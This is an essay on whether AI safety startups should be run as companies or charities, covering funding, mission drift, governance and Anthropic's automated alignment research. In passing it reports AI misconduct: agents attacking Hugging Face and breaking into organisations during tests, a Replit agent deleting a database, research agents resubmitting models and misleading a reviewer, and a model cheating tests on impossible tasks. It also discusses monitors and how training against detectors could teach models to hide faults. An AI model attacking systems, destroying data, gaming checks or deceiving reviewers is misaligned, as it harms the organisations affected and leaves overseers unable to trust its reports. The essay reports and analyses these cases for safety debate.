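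The $190 billion is also a poor guide to what alignment startups could raise, because most of it goes to companies that build or use AI. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new AI research companies that had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. So some venture investors will wait for research to pay off, but most of that research is meant to produce much more capable AI. Safe Superintelligence, one of the best known of these companies, has reportedly raised $8 billion. It says it will keep safety ahead of capabilities, but it intends to advance both.

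Kontext, a startup that stops AI agents from taking unauthorised actions, raised $4 million (Tech.eu, *Kontext raises $4M for runtime security platform for AI agents*, 2026), one two-thousandth of what Safe Superintelligence has raised. Kontext is at a much earlier stage, so the gap isn't a fair measure of investors' interest, but it does show that we can infer little from a large total about where the money goes.

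Even if alignment work never attracts much venture money, selling products could still be worthwhile for the feedback and distribution. Donors would then have to fund the companies' growth, or the companies would have to stay small. Hobbhahn himself suggests that some safety research belongs in a small consultancy or a division of a larger organisation that can afford to lose money on it.

### Revenue as a check on research

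A startup whose monitor raises too many false alarms will hear about it within weeks and may lose the customer. A grant-funded team can spend years on a tool that no company would install, as long as its funders like the idea. Mawby and Landes add that a failed startup goes bankrupt publicly, while research that nobody adopts tends to disappear without others learning from the failure. AE Studio advises researchers who cannot tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole to pick a smaller problem and let customers judge the solution.

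But customers can only judge what they notice. AE Studio concedes in a footnote that this approach ties a company to society's perception of reality instead of to reality itself. If a monitor misses an agent's hidden aims, the company selling it will lose no customers over the failure until the agent acts on those aims.

Even after an obvious alignment failure, customers may buy something other than alignment research. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked startup founders what was on their minds after the Hugging Face attack and found that it was cybersecurity (*For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*). Modal, which runs computing infrastructure for AI companies, has been using advanced models to find holes in its own systems, partly replacing expensive consultants. This is sensible, since it would make Modal harder for a rogue agent to break into, but it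 would not help anyone find out why OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

A deeper difficulty affects nonprofits as much as companies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that most sciences correct their mistakes by repeated trial. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a very capable and possibly misaligned model in charge of something dangerous to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the behaviour they care about, and a paying customer is no better at that judgement than a grantmaker.

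Watching AI systems at work sometimes reveals failures that nobody had thought to test for. After its models broke into real organisations during tests run with Irregular, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Hobbhahn argues that companies with products get large amounts of real-world data that would otherwise be hard to obtain. This argument is better than the one about revenue, because the agents' records are useful whether or not the customer is happy, and a vendor sees those records as part of its job.

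Revenue is a good guide to whether a tool is fast, easy to install and accurate about common failures. For rare failures, a company needs its own theory of what could go wrong, and Hobbhahn says it must develop some techniques before any feedback exists. A startup without such a theory could still be useful by selling methods that other researchers have developed and tested.

### Getting safeguards into use

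Mawby and Landes think products spread further than research because a manager who would never read an alignment paper can still approve a purchase. They compare AI to card payments. All card fraud ends with a bank releasing the money, but the shop's terminal, the payment processor and the card network each have a chance to stop it earlier. Similarly, a request to an AI system passes through several companies' software on its way to a model, and an agent's actions pass through more on the way out. Somebody could sell a safeguard for each of these points.

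According to Tech.eu, Kontext's software sits between an agent and the tools it uses, and checks each action against the agent's identity, its assigned task and what the agent is trying to change. Customers can first see what the rules would have blocked, then turn on blocking. If a paper only described these checks, each company would have to build them itself. Mawby and Landes add that a government can more easily require a safeguard once companies can buy it.

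An extra layer of safeguards helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the other layers miss. Suppose a developer's safeguards and a customer's monitor each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if both rely on similar language models that miss the same actions, up to 10% could get through. Bowkis and colleagues warn of the same problem in assessing safety evidence, where ten reassuring studies can all be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption.

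A product installed by customers also misses what happens inside AI developers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a monitor at a bank or a hospital would not have detected the attack. Hobbhahn still thinks the developers have the most influence on safety, with outside products as additional layers of protection.

Papers may spread changes to how models learn even further than products do. A developer that adopts a better training method from a paper changes the model for all its customers, and researchers often publish the code too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), for instance, came with a free AI agent that finds safety failures and trains them out with little human help. If products don't spread safety work more widely than papers, safety researchers would do better to focus on the few companies that train the most capable models, where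 convincing a dozen engineers could matter more than having a sales team.

### Whether methods work on more capable systems

Hobbhahn calls transfer a "very load-bearing assumption" and writes that people who expect safety to depend on theoretical progress should not be convinced by his case.

His first reason for expecting transfer is that future systems will resemble present ones. He thinks the first AI able to automate AI research will be a transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and in learning on the job, but not a fundamentally different approach. Since late 2024, researchers have seen what he calls "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.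 Ordinary users have encountered some too, such as when an AI agent deleted a database on the coding platform Replit.

His second reason is that some problems customers have today overlap with the dangerous ones. The same access controls can restrict a dishonest employee and a misaligned model. A company that builds a monitor for leaked data can make it accurate by improving it on thousands of ordinary cases, far more than scheming alone would ever provide, and then adapt it to look for scheming.

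Some safety products will probably carry over to new model designs better than others. A rule that stops an agent from opening the payroll file restricts the action, so it applies however the model was designed, although a more capable agent may find a way around the rule or persuade someone to change it. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning is more fragile, because future models might reason in a form that people can't read. Hobbhahn answers that agents will keep communicating with other software in English or code for longer than they reason in readable form. He also expects many interpretability methods to work on any model design, or at least to transfer in part.

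Other people expect a break between today's models and more advanced ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that models can misbehave in more ways as they become more capable. A sufficiently advanced model might, for example, manipulate its own training, and a tool built for today's agents would never have been used to detect that. AE Studio acknowledges that progress that looks smooth may change abruptly, after which methods that used to work no longer do.

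AE Studio replies that companies can detect when a method breaks down, and that this evidence should persuade more people than theory has. It adds that an idea that fails on larger systems may, after enough revisions, turn into one that works. Both replies assume there is some time between the first failure and a disaster, and AE Studio admits that a very fast rise in capabilities would make breakdowns harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues think there may be no such time, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

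One commenter on AE Studio's essay expected methods to change greatly once AI passes human intelligence, but still wanted to join an alignment startup. They reasoned that within three to five years the large developers would be desperate for people with alignment experience and would buy such companies. On this view, the staff's skills would transfer even if the startup's product did not.

Researchers cannot test a method on systems that do not exist yet, but they can test whether it still works after smaller increases in capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents found ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The improvements held up when the same methods were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. That is mildly encouraging, though the larger models were still far less capable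 than the best ones. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Hobbhahn expects future AI to come from that kind of training, so such an experiment would be a better test of his premise than applying the methods to larger models.

Chen and colleagues also found that improving a model's score on a single test did not improve the model generally, while improving its scores on several different tests at once did. A vendor that tunes its product to one large customer's complaints might have the same problem.

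How much of the work needs to transfer depends on how much extra money a product brings in. Suppose, using invented figures, that a research group could raise $5 million in grants or $20 million from investors, and that it would spend all of the investors' money on its product. The group should take the investment if more than 25% of the product work carries over to more capable systems, because 25% of $20 million equals the $5 million it could raise in grants. At 40%, the product work is worth as much as $8 million of research, and at 10% it is worth only $2 million. If nothing carries over, customers may still have a good reason to buy the product, such as preventing deleted databases, but people mainly concerned about much more capable AI should fund theory or governance instead.

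### Whether the work would happen anyway

Hobbhahn expects AI safety to become a large industry. Security accounts for perhaps 5 to 10% of IT spending, and he thinks AI safety could take a similar share of an economy in which AI does much of the work, though the share could be far smaller if alignment turns out to be easy. He concludes that some safety companies will be worth billions, and that people who understand extreme risks should lead them.

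One objection is that if safety is going to be so profitable, ordinary entrepreneurs will supply it, and people who care about safety for its own sake should work on something that nobody will pay for. Hobbhahn answers that someone has to create a market like this, or it could take years to appear. Ordinary entrepreneurs would wait for customers to demand protection, and by then a disaster may have happened. They would also struggle to hire, because most of the people who understand the problem work for nonprofits or the large developers.

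Mawby and Landes think entrepreneurs often overlook good opportunities. Companies had been taking payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe, whose software made it easy for programmers, was not founded until 2010.

These replies support a smaller claim than the premise. If a rival would have launched the same monitor two years later, the startup deserves credit only for those two years of protection. Two years could still matter a great deal if very capable AI is close. The same reasoning applies to staff. A startup adds to safety research if it hires an engineer who would otherwise have worked on advertising software, but only moves that research if it hires a researcher away from a nonprofit. Mawby and Landes defend startups that keep their findings secret on the grounds that secret research is better than none, but they explicitly assume that these companies bring in new people and money.

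The large AI developers are a more serious problem for this premise than other startups. They have more computing power than any startup, can change the models themselves, and have commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice. According to Dotan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic are also turning cyber-defence into a business, which puts them in competition with startups that planned to begin by selling security. Anthropic has also begun to automate alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described early experiments in April, and the company published a larger study in August.

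### Anthropic's automated researchers

The August study, which Chen and colleagues describe in detail, asked whether AI agents could do a well-defined part of an alignment researcher's job. It covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each one, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
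2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or imitated a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it, and the agents tried again, for up to 48 hours.

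The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

If a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which for two results is the square root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another scores 60%. A method that closes the whole gap on one test and none of it on the other scores zero.

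Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw and on nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The agents' advantage over human researchers is less impressive than it first looks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. But the best human proposal did much better, and Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over it at 20%. The 28 researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and because the scores are noisy, the best one will be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and do not treat the comparison as a direct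 contest. They also found that giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

The cost may matter more to a startup than who won. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips or the supporting agents.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The score covered only the ten failures in the study, and the unfinished version had already received some alignment training.

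The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. The evaluator tested for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, which may be why the paper now says the methods "largely" preserved capability. Anthropic's first version did not include the word "largely".

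The main limitation is that the agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be much less trustworthy where success is a matter of judgement. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss. Current models also behave worse on very hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

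Anthropic has released the system for anyone to use, so a startup would have trouble charging for fixes to well-known failures. It might do better by selling tests for failures. Chen and colleagues write that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no test, and they suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. A company that monitors agents for hundreds of customers would be well placed to find and share those examples, if it could do so without exposing customers' private code. It could also independently check a developer's claims of success. Hobbhahn gives this kind of independence as a reason for outside companies to exist even if the developers do more safety research.

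A safety startup could make money and keep prices down even if AI developers or later startups would have done all of its work just as soon. In that case, its founders would have had little effect on the risk that led them to start it.

### Whether safety tools speed up the race

A commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay called the difficulty of making AI behave "an important brake" on its development. The commenter imagined developers treating each new alignment technique as permission to race harder at the same level of risk. Suppose developers release five major models a year, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of about 1%. If a new safety tool halves the risk per model but developers then release ten models a year, the total is still about 1%. If they release fifteen, it rises to about 1.5%.

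A defender of the essay replied that money and national security drive the race, not the availability of alignment research, and that making AI's mistakes less obvious would have little effect on the race. AE Studio similarly thinks it is too late to worry about small contributions to capabilities, since far more researchers already work on capabilities than on alignment. In its survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities should be avoided. Hobbhahn gave much the same reply about monitors.

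Ralston partly agrees with the objection and presents it as a selling point. He argues that AI will stall unless someone reduces its risks, much as the internet economy depends on a $300 billion cybersecurity industry. If he is right, safety products do remove something that holds AI back. Someone should welcome that if they think AI is mainly held back by unjustified distrust, but not if they think the distrust is justified.

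Recent events suggest that visible failures slow AI development, or at least create pressure to slow it. thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, traces a surge of concern among American voters and politicians to the Hugging Face attack and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about the dangers of AI. In one national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, although AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues by importance to voters. But it took a dramatic attack, not everyday errors, to cause this concern, so products that prevent only everyday errors might do little to weaken the pressure to slow down.

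The opposite worry is that people who care about safety hold back too much for fear of advancing capabilities. One of AE Studio's co-authors guessed that this restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving progress on safety. On those figures, restraint is clearly counterproductive. If very capable AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, restraint would delay it by about six months, but safety researchers working at half speed would get through only about 5.3 years' worth of work instead of ten.

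The figures are a guess, though, and the co-author says such effects are hard to estimate. The estimated loss of half of all safety progress depends partly on the assumption that the people most worried about safety do unusually important research. In general, restraint increases the amount of safety work done before very capable AI arrives only if it slows capabilities by a larger percentage than it slows safety. The calculation also leaves out the value of the extra time itself, which governments could use to pass laws, and it assumes that developers wouldn't move faster if they had better safety tools.

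If they do respond that way, the products still worth supporting are those that can stop or delay a developer's plans, such as evaluations that can hold back a release, and those that expose failures developers would rather not discuss. Developers will be less eager to buy these than tools that help them launch sooner. Even Ralston doubts that profit alone will resolve the most serious dangers, and he calls for public money and international cooperation.

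## Whether companies keep to safety once they depend on revenue

Developers are least eager to buy the safety tools that could stop or delay their plans, so a startup that makes such tools will always be tempted to make something else. This can lead to mission drift, a gradual move from an organisation's stated purpose towards whatever brings in money. The drift can take years, and the company may keep its name, founders and mission statement throughout.

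A startup that changes its product hasn't necessarily drifted from safety. Suppose it stops selling tests for deception and builds monitors instead. It had a good reason to change if models had learned to recognise the tests, but it drifted if the tests still worked and it switched because monitors sold for three times as much. Outsiders will have trouble telling which happened, because the startup will probably say the tests had stopped working either way. It helps to know whether the startup said beforehand what would change its mind, and whether it would have switched if monitors paid no better than tests.

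### Where customers pull a safety company

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research calls this "getting pulled sideways" and describes three ways it could happen.

A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers and then move on to capability tests and training environments, which pay better. The same engineers can build all of these because the products need similar parts. A test of whether an agent hides its failures needs a realistic simulated workplace and a program that scores the results, and so does an environment that rewards the agent for finishing tasks. The company can therefore move engineers off safety work one project at a time, without anyone deciding to give it up.

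A company that sells safety monitors might gradually shift towards measuring performance, because customers may look at productivity charts every week but think about the safety alarm only when it goes off.

A company might also switch from selling to AI developers, who are few, to selling to ordinary businesses. Hobbhahn objects to this only if the company has no clear argument that the new work will help with more capable systems. A company might be able to make that argument for a monitor for a bank's coding agents, but probably not for a tool that keeps the bank's chatbot polite.

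A founder could justify each of these steps. Selling training environments helps the company grow, which leaves more money for safety, and building monitors for ordinary failures teaches engineers to build better monitors in general. Hobbhahn thinks both arguments can be true, but that founders will struggle to tell when they are. For example, a company with ten employees, all working on safety, might start selling training environments and grow to a hundred employees, with fifteen working on safety. A founder could honestly describe this as progress because the company does 50% more safety research than before, but it also now employs 85 people to make models more capable.

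A commenter on the essay thinks founders should worry less about this. Many successful startups changed direction at least once before they found a product that sold, so founders who insist on the perfect safety product from the start are likely to fail. The commenter suggests they build whatever customers want, then use the money and a large team to build the safety product a year later. Incentives do change as a company grows, because it can refuse work it once had to take. But after that year the company will also have customers, investors and employees who came for the first product and will want the profits spent on improving it.

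### Whether charities drift less

Some people in AI safety advise founders to try a nonprofit first, because a company distorts their incentives far more. A charity has to please its funders, but the funders usually want to make AI safer too, so at worst the charity follows their judgement instead of its own. Customers usually buy a product to solve their own problems, not to make the world safer. A company can raise more money, but that doesn't help if the work is going in the wrong direction, and in AI safety it's easy to do harm while trying to help. People who hold this view still accept a company as a fallback when the research is expensive and the few funders who could afford it have said no.

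Grant-funded research drifts too, however. A researcher whose next grant depends on publications has a reason to choose questions that will produce a paper within a year. A charity with three possible funders soon learns what those three like. And for some products, making sales is close to the purpose anyway. An evaluation that no developer adopts does nothing for safety, so a company that has to persuade developers to use its evaluations is at least working on a real obstacle. (The developers might, of course, adopt an evaluation that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.)

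The objection that companies will drift from safety once they depend on revenue seems right about failures that customers don't notice. A funder who cares about deception can ask why a charity has stopped studying it, but a customer who bought a monitor to protect passwords has no reason to ask the company that. The objection is weaker for tools that customers can judge for themselves. There, a few funders who share a mistaken idea could do more damage than a market would.

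Hobbhahn would like founders to be able to delay choosing between a company and a charity. A funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would then become an investment if the founders started a company or a donation if they started a charity. He says a few existing programmes come close to this. Founders would not have to defend a business plan before they know whether it makes sense, although a funder who hopes for a return will prefer that they start a company.

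### Goodfire's plan to use interpretability in training

Critics of Goodfire, the interpretability company, suspect that it has started to drift away from safety. In *Our Approach to Safety* (December 2024), Goodfire promised regular safety audits, openness about its safety measures, collaboration with AI safety researchers and responsible development of its tools. In February 2026, alongside a large funding round, it made "intentional design", its name for steering training with interpretability tools, a main part of its research. Critics wanted to keep those tools as an independent check.

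But Goodfire had described this direction at least half a year before the announcement, which counts against the idea that the 2026 investors brought it about. In July 2025 its chief executive, Eric Ho, used the phrase "intentional design" in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, where he wrote that interpretability should let people fix faults as well as find them. His example was a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the release, and Ho thought better tools might have let them trace that feeling to a cause. The promises of December 2024 are too general to help much in judging the change, because a company could keep all of them and still use interpretability in training.

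A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* refines the worry that a model will learn to fool any lie detector used in its training. A developer can examine a model's behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal numbers. If training on behaviour teaches the model to hide something, the written reasoning may reveal it, and if the model has learned to disguise its reasoning, the internals may still reveal it. But if the developer trains on the internals too, no further check remains. The commenter also expects developers to use any profitable method unless somebody proves that it hides faults, when they should wait for evidence that it doesn't.

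Goodfire agrees that the obvious methods fail. If engineers block the part of a training step that teaches an unwanted habit, the model learns the habit another way, because the training still rewards it. Goodfire instead tries to arrange the training so that the wanted behaviour is the easiest to learn. In its experiment on hallucinations, the detector kept working through billions of tokens (word fragments) of training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* replies that choosing what a model learns works only if people can correctly interpret every part of each training step, and that because they can't, the pressure moves to the parts nobody has understood.

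Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. This is appealing in practice because training tools run constantly and must use little compute, while a developer could run a slow, thorough test once before release. But Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models store information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others. It calls all the possible solutions "currently hypothetical" and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

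Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who wrote the essay defending this research, thinks only experiments can settle the matter. All training rewards an imperfect substitute for what the developer wants, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He does think some versions are more dangerous than others. If engineers train against a fixed detector, they can probably build a new one afterwards that works. But if they rebuild the detector every hundred steps and keep training against it, the model may end up with internals that no such detector can read. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the independent check that critics want to protect.

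One critic in that discussion believed Goodfire would end up selling these methods to the leading AI developers, because it was hard to see where else investors expected more than $1.2 billion in profits to come from. Nanda, who had talked to the company, doubted that this was the main plan. Goodfire has customers who use its tools for science, and he thought investors might have made a speculative bet on an exciting field. He also expected the developers to find the methods too troublesome to add to their training systems. Another commenter thought adding them would take a few days.

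In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist and chief technology officer accept that the methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet. Outsiders can check whether the company follows this advice. If Goodfire sold the methods to a leading developer for the developer's main training runs before Goodfire had a tested way of catching hidden faults, it would be going against its own advice, and revenue would be the likely explanation. Its actions so far look more like a disagreement about research strategy than mission drift.

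### Apollo Research since its conversion

Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and that it could not keep up as a nonprofit. Apollo had said publicly in 2023 that it might convert, so its donors had some warning. It also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it was taking and paid the nonprofit that amount, which addresses the worry that donors had unknowingly paid for a private company's assets.

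Apollo set up a separate product team so that researchers wouldn't have to justify their work by product sales. Donors still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. But its product plan is close to one of the routes Hobbhahn warns about. Apollo intends to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, and then adapt its tools for a broader market. Following this plan would not be drift, because Apollo announced it in advance and gave a reason for expecting the work to transfer to more capable systems. But under this plan, few people outside the company would notice if Apollo started choosing features simply because ordinary businesses liked them.

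Apollo's record since January is mostly reassuring. It has released Watcher and tested two developers' monitors, but by May its first priority was research on how scheming arises. A company putting revenue first would be unlikely to choose that, since it can't sell the findings. But customers who buy Watcher as a security tool may not care whether later versions get better at detecting deception.

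All of this happened within nine months of the conversion, while Apollo still had newly raised money to spend. Its conduct when it needs more money will be a better test of whether it keeps to safety.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to put the public's interest ahead of profit, and critics often cite them as examples of companies that drifted from that promise. But they are much bigger than any alignment startup, and they sell AI models instead of safety tools.

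OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped the returns that investors and employees could earn. When it announced plans to change this structure in late 2024, critics including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in, saying the plan would take control away from the nonprofit and remove most of the safeguards. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, *Arizona State Law Journal*, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in late 2025, but that the nonprofit kept control. A critic can see a company that loosens its commitments whenever it needs capital, while a defender can answer that the nonprofit is still legally in charge after ten years and enormous investments.

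Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one, under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is some evidence that companies weaken voluntary promises under competition. One defence of it is that nobody is safer if a careful company stops while a careless one catches up. Whether or not that makes the change wise, Anthropic had competitors when it made the original promise, and a promise to pause matters only when the company would lose something by pausing. In September, however, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which is unlikely to bring in much revenue.

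Weiss declines to judge the general idea by these two companies, since two cases can't separate the effects of a legal structure from the effects of everything else about a company. The two companies are also a poor guide to smaller startups. An alignment startup needs far less money than a company training the largest models, so it may depend less on investors, but it also has less power to make them accept unusual terms.

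### What public benefit status does

Founders of safety companies often set them up as public benefit corporations. Directors of these corporations must weigh the public purpose against profit, but in Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, they meet this duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision and do not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Almost any honest decision passes that test, including one to sell training environments.

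Enforcement is even weaker, because only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, and they would gain from any extra profit the neglect produced. According to Weiss, no such suit has been reported in Delaware. Attorneys general supervise nonprofits but not public benefit corporations, so a charity that converts into one also loses a possible enforcer, though perhaps not a very active one.

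Founders may choose this status for a different reason, to protect themselves from shareholders who want more profit and less safety. Weiss thinks they need little protection. The directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety if they believe accidents would hurt the business in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Venture investors also hardly ever sue founders, because other founders would then avoid their money.

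Public benefit status at least does not seem to deter investors. A founder of Fulcrum Research, a safety startup, wrote under Hobbhahn's essay that no early investor had cared about it, and thought the same was true for another startup, Theorem Labs. Weiss, however, fears that unusual legal forms put investors off. Between 2013 and 2019, investors made 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall, but that may only mean that few founders chose the form. If investors don't mind the status, that is probably because it takes so little away from them.

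### Who has the power to say no

A company can give control to people who don't profit from it, but OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows how this can fail. Its nonprofit board had complete legal control when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, said it would hire him. Almost all employees threatened to quit, and investors considered writing off their holdings. Within five days the board had taken Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

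Weiss uses an invented example to explain why even directors who care only about the public might give in to an investor. Suppose a product would be worth 5 units to society if released today, or 15 if the company first added a safety feature. An investor threatens to stop all funding unless the company releases it now. Without the money the company would close and society would get nothing, so the directors accept the 5, and society loses the other 10. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the directors let the company close, and society loses those 5 units of good. Only directors who refused to accept any avoidable risk could ignore the threat every time, and they would also block products that do more good than harm.

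Investors can threaten to withhold money because they pay in stages. A monitoring startup that has $6 million and spends $500,000 a month, for example, has a year to raise more. If its current investors refuse to contribute, other investors will wonder whether they know of a problem. The current investors can therefore press for a change of plan, such as more work on performance charts, without holding a majority of the votes.

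Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so he had one vote in three, and mission directors would have the same share of votes on a six-seat board. The announcement mentions no veto, and without one the other directors can outvote the mission directors. Mission directors can still object before the company commits to a plan, and a public resignation would embarrass the company.

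Independent directors may also lack the knowledge to use their power well. Weiss points out that founders nearly always understand their technology better than outsiders on the board. An outside director can still judge a proposal to sell training environments about as well as a founder can, but may have no way of knowing if engineers gradually spend less time on detecting deception and the monitor gets worse at it.

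A veto over particular decisions would probably protect the mission better than a general duty to consider it. Weiss notes that even an ordinary company can write vetoes into its charter or its agreements with shareholders. For instance, a startup could require the mission directors' consent before selling anything to a developer's capabilities team. Investors would presumably object to this more than to public benefit status, because it could cost them money.

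Employees can have as much informal power as investors. OpenAI's employees used it to bring back a chief executive, but the staff of an alignment startup might use it to defend the company's mission. These staff have scarce skills, and many took the job because they worry about AI. If half of a company's interpretability researchers threatened to leave over a contract, the company would have to take the threat seriously. This protection weakens as the company hires more people who joined for the salary or the shares.

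### Profit caps and friendly investors

A cap on profits is meant to discourage investors from pushing the company to take more risks, since they gain nothing from doing so once they have earned the maximum. Weiss shows that a cap can also lead them to oppose safety measures that would pay for themselves.

Suppose two investors each own half of a company that would sell for $100 million, and one investor's return is capped at $50 million. A new safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the price to $120 million, because it prevents lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. With the feature, the uncapped investor would receive $60 million or $45 million, an average of $52.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than without it. The capped investor would receive $50 million or $45 million, an average of $47.5 million, which is $2.5 million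 less than without it. The capped investor therefore has a financial reason to vote against the feature.

A much lower cap of $5 million would leave that investor with the same amount whatever happened, so it would vote in the public's interest if it cared even slightly about the public. But hardly any venture fund would invest on those terms. A cap of $500 million would make no difference in this example. Critics said OpenAI's caps were too high to matter, since its earliest investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in. Weiss suggests the caps did matter if investors pushed for the restructuring, as reported.

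Caps on financial returns also do not change investors' other aims. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture units, which invest on behalf of large companies. Only 11% of the units put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. Large companies with such units took part in deals that supplied almost 90% of the money invested in generative AI startups in roughly the first nine months of 2023. An AI developer that invested in an interpretability startup might want the startup's tools before competitors got them, or want it to work on problems that slow down the developer's own products.

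Safety companies can instead choose investors who share their purpose. Apollo says its investors understand and support its mission, and they include two safety-focused funds, Juniper Ventures and Geoff Ralston's Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. More investors wanted to take part than Apollo had room for, so it could be selective. Choosing investors this way is probably the most useful protection a young company can have, because it reduces the chance that anyone will make threats.

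It may not last, however. Ralston's fund makes only small initial investments, so if Apollo ever needs $50 million, it will have to find most of it elsewhere. Even friendly funds have to return money to their own investors within about ten years. Early customers can help, because a company that covers its costs can turn down an investor's conditions. But it then depends on those customers, and if three AI developers provide most of its revenue, any of them could make much the same threat.

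### How often companies drift

Apollo and Goodfire are too few to show how often safety startups drift from safety. Even if neither ever drifts, 78% of all such companies still could. At that rate, the chance that two companies picked at random would both not drift is 22% of 22%, or about 5%, which is unlikely but possible. If none of thirty companies drifted, even a true rate of 10% would be hard to believe, because the chance of that result would be only about 4%.

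Judging by famous companies would also be misleading. People soon forget startups that refuse profitable work and then run out of money, which makes drift away from safety look more common than it was. But drift could look less common than it was if companies that quietly turn into ordinary software businesses drop off lists of safety startups.

A useful record would therefore start with every safety startup founded in, say, 2024 to 2026 and follow each one even if it failed or changed its name. Somebody would save its original mission and product plans, then record these things every year:

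- how much of its revenue came from each product, and from what kind of customer
- how many of its staff worked on problems that matter for more capable systems
- what it had stopped doing, and why
- when it had last raised money, and how soon it would need more.

Reviewers who didn't know about the finances could then judge whether each change served the company's original purpose. If the changes they judged worst tended to come shortly before a funding round, that would be good evidence of pressure from investors. The same record for charities would show whether they drift from their purpose less than companies do. Most of these figures are private, but funds that specialise in safety could ask for them as a condition of investing and publish the totals without naming the companies.

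## What investors have funded so far

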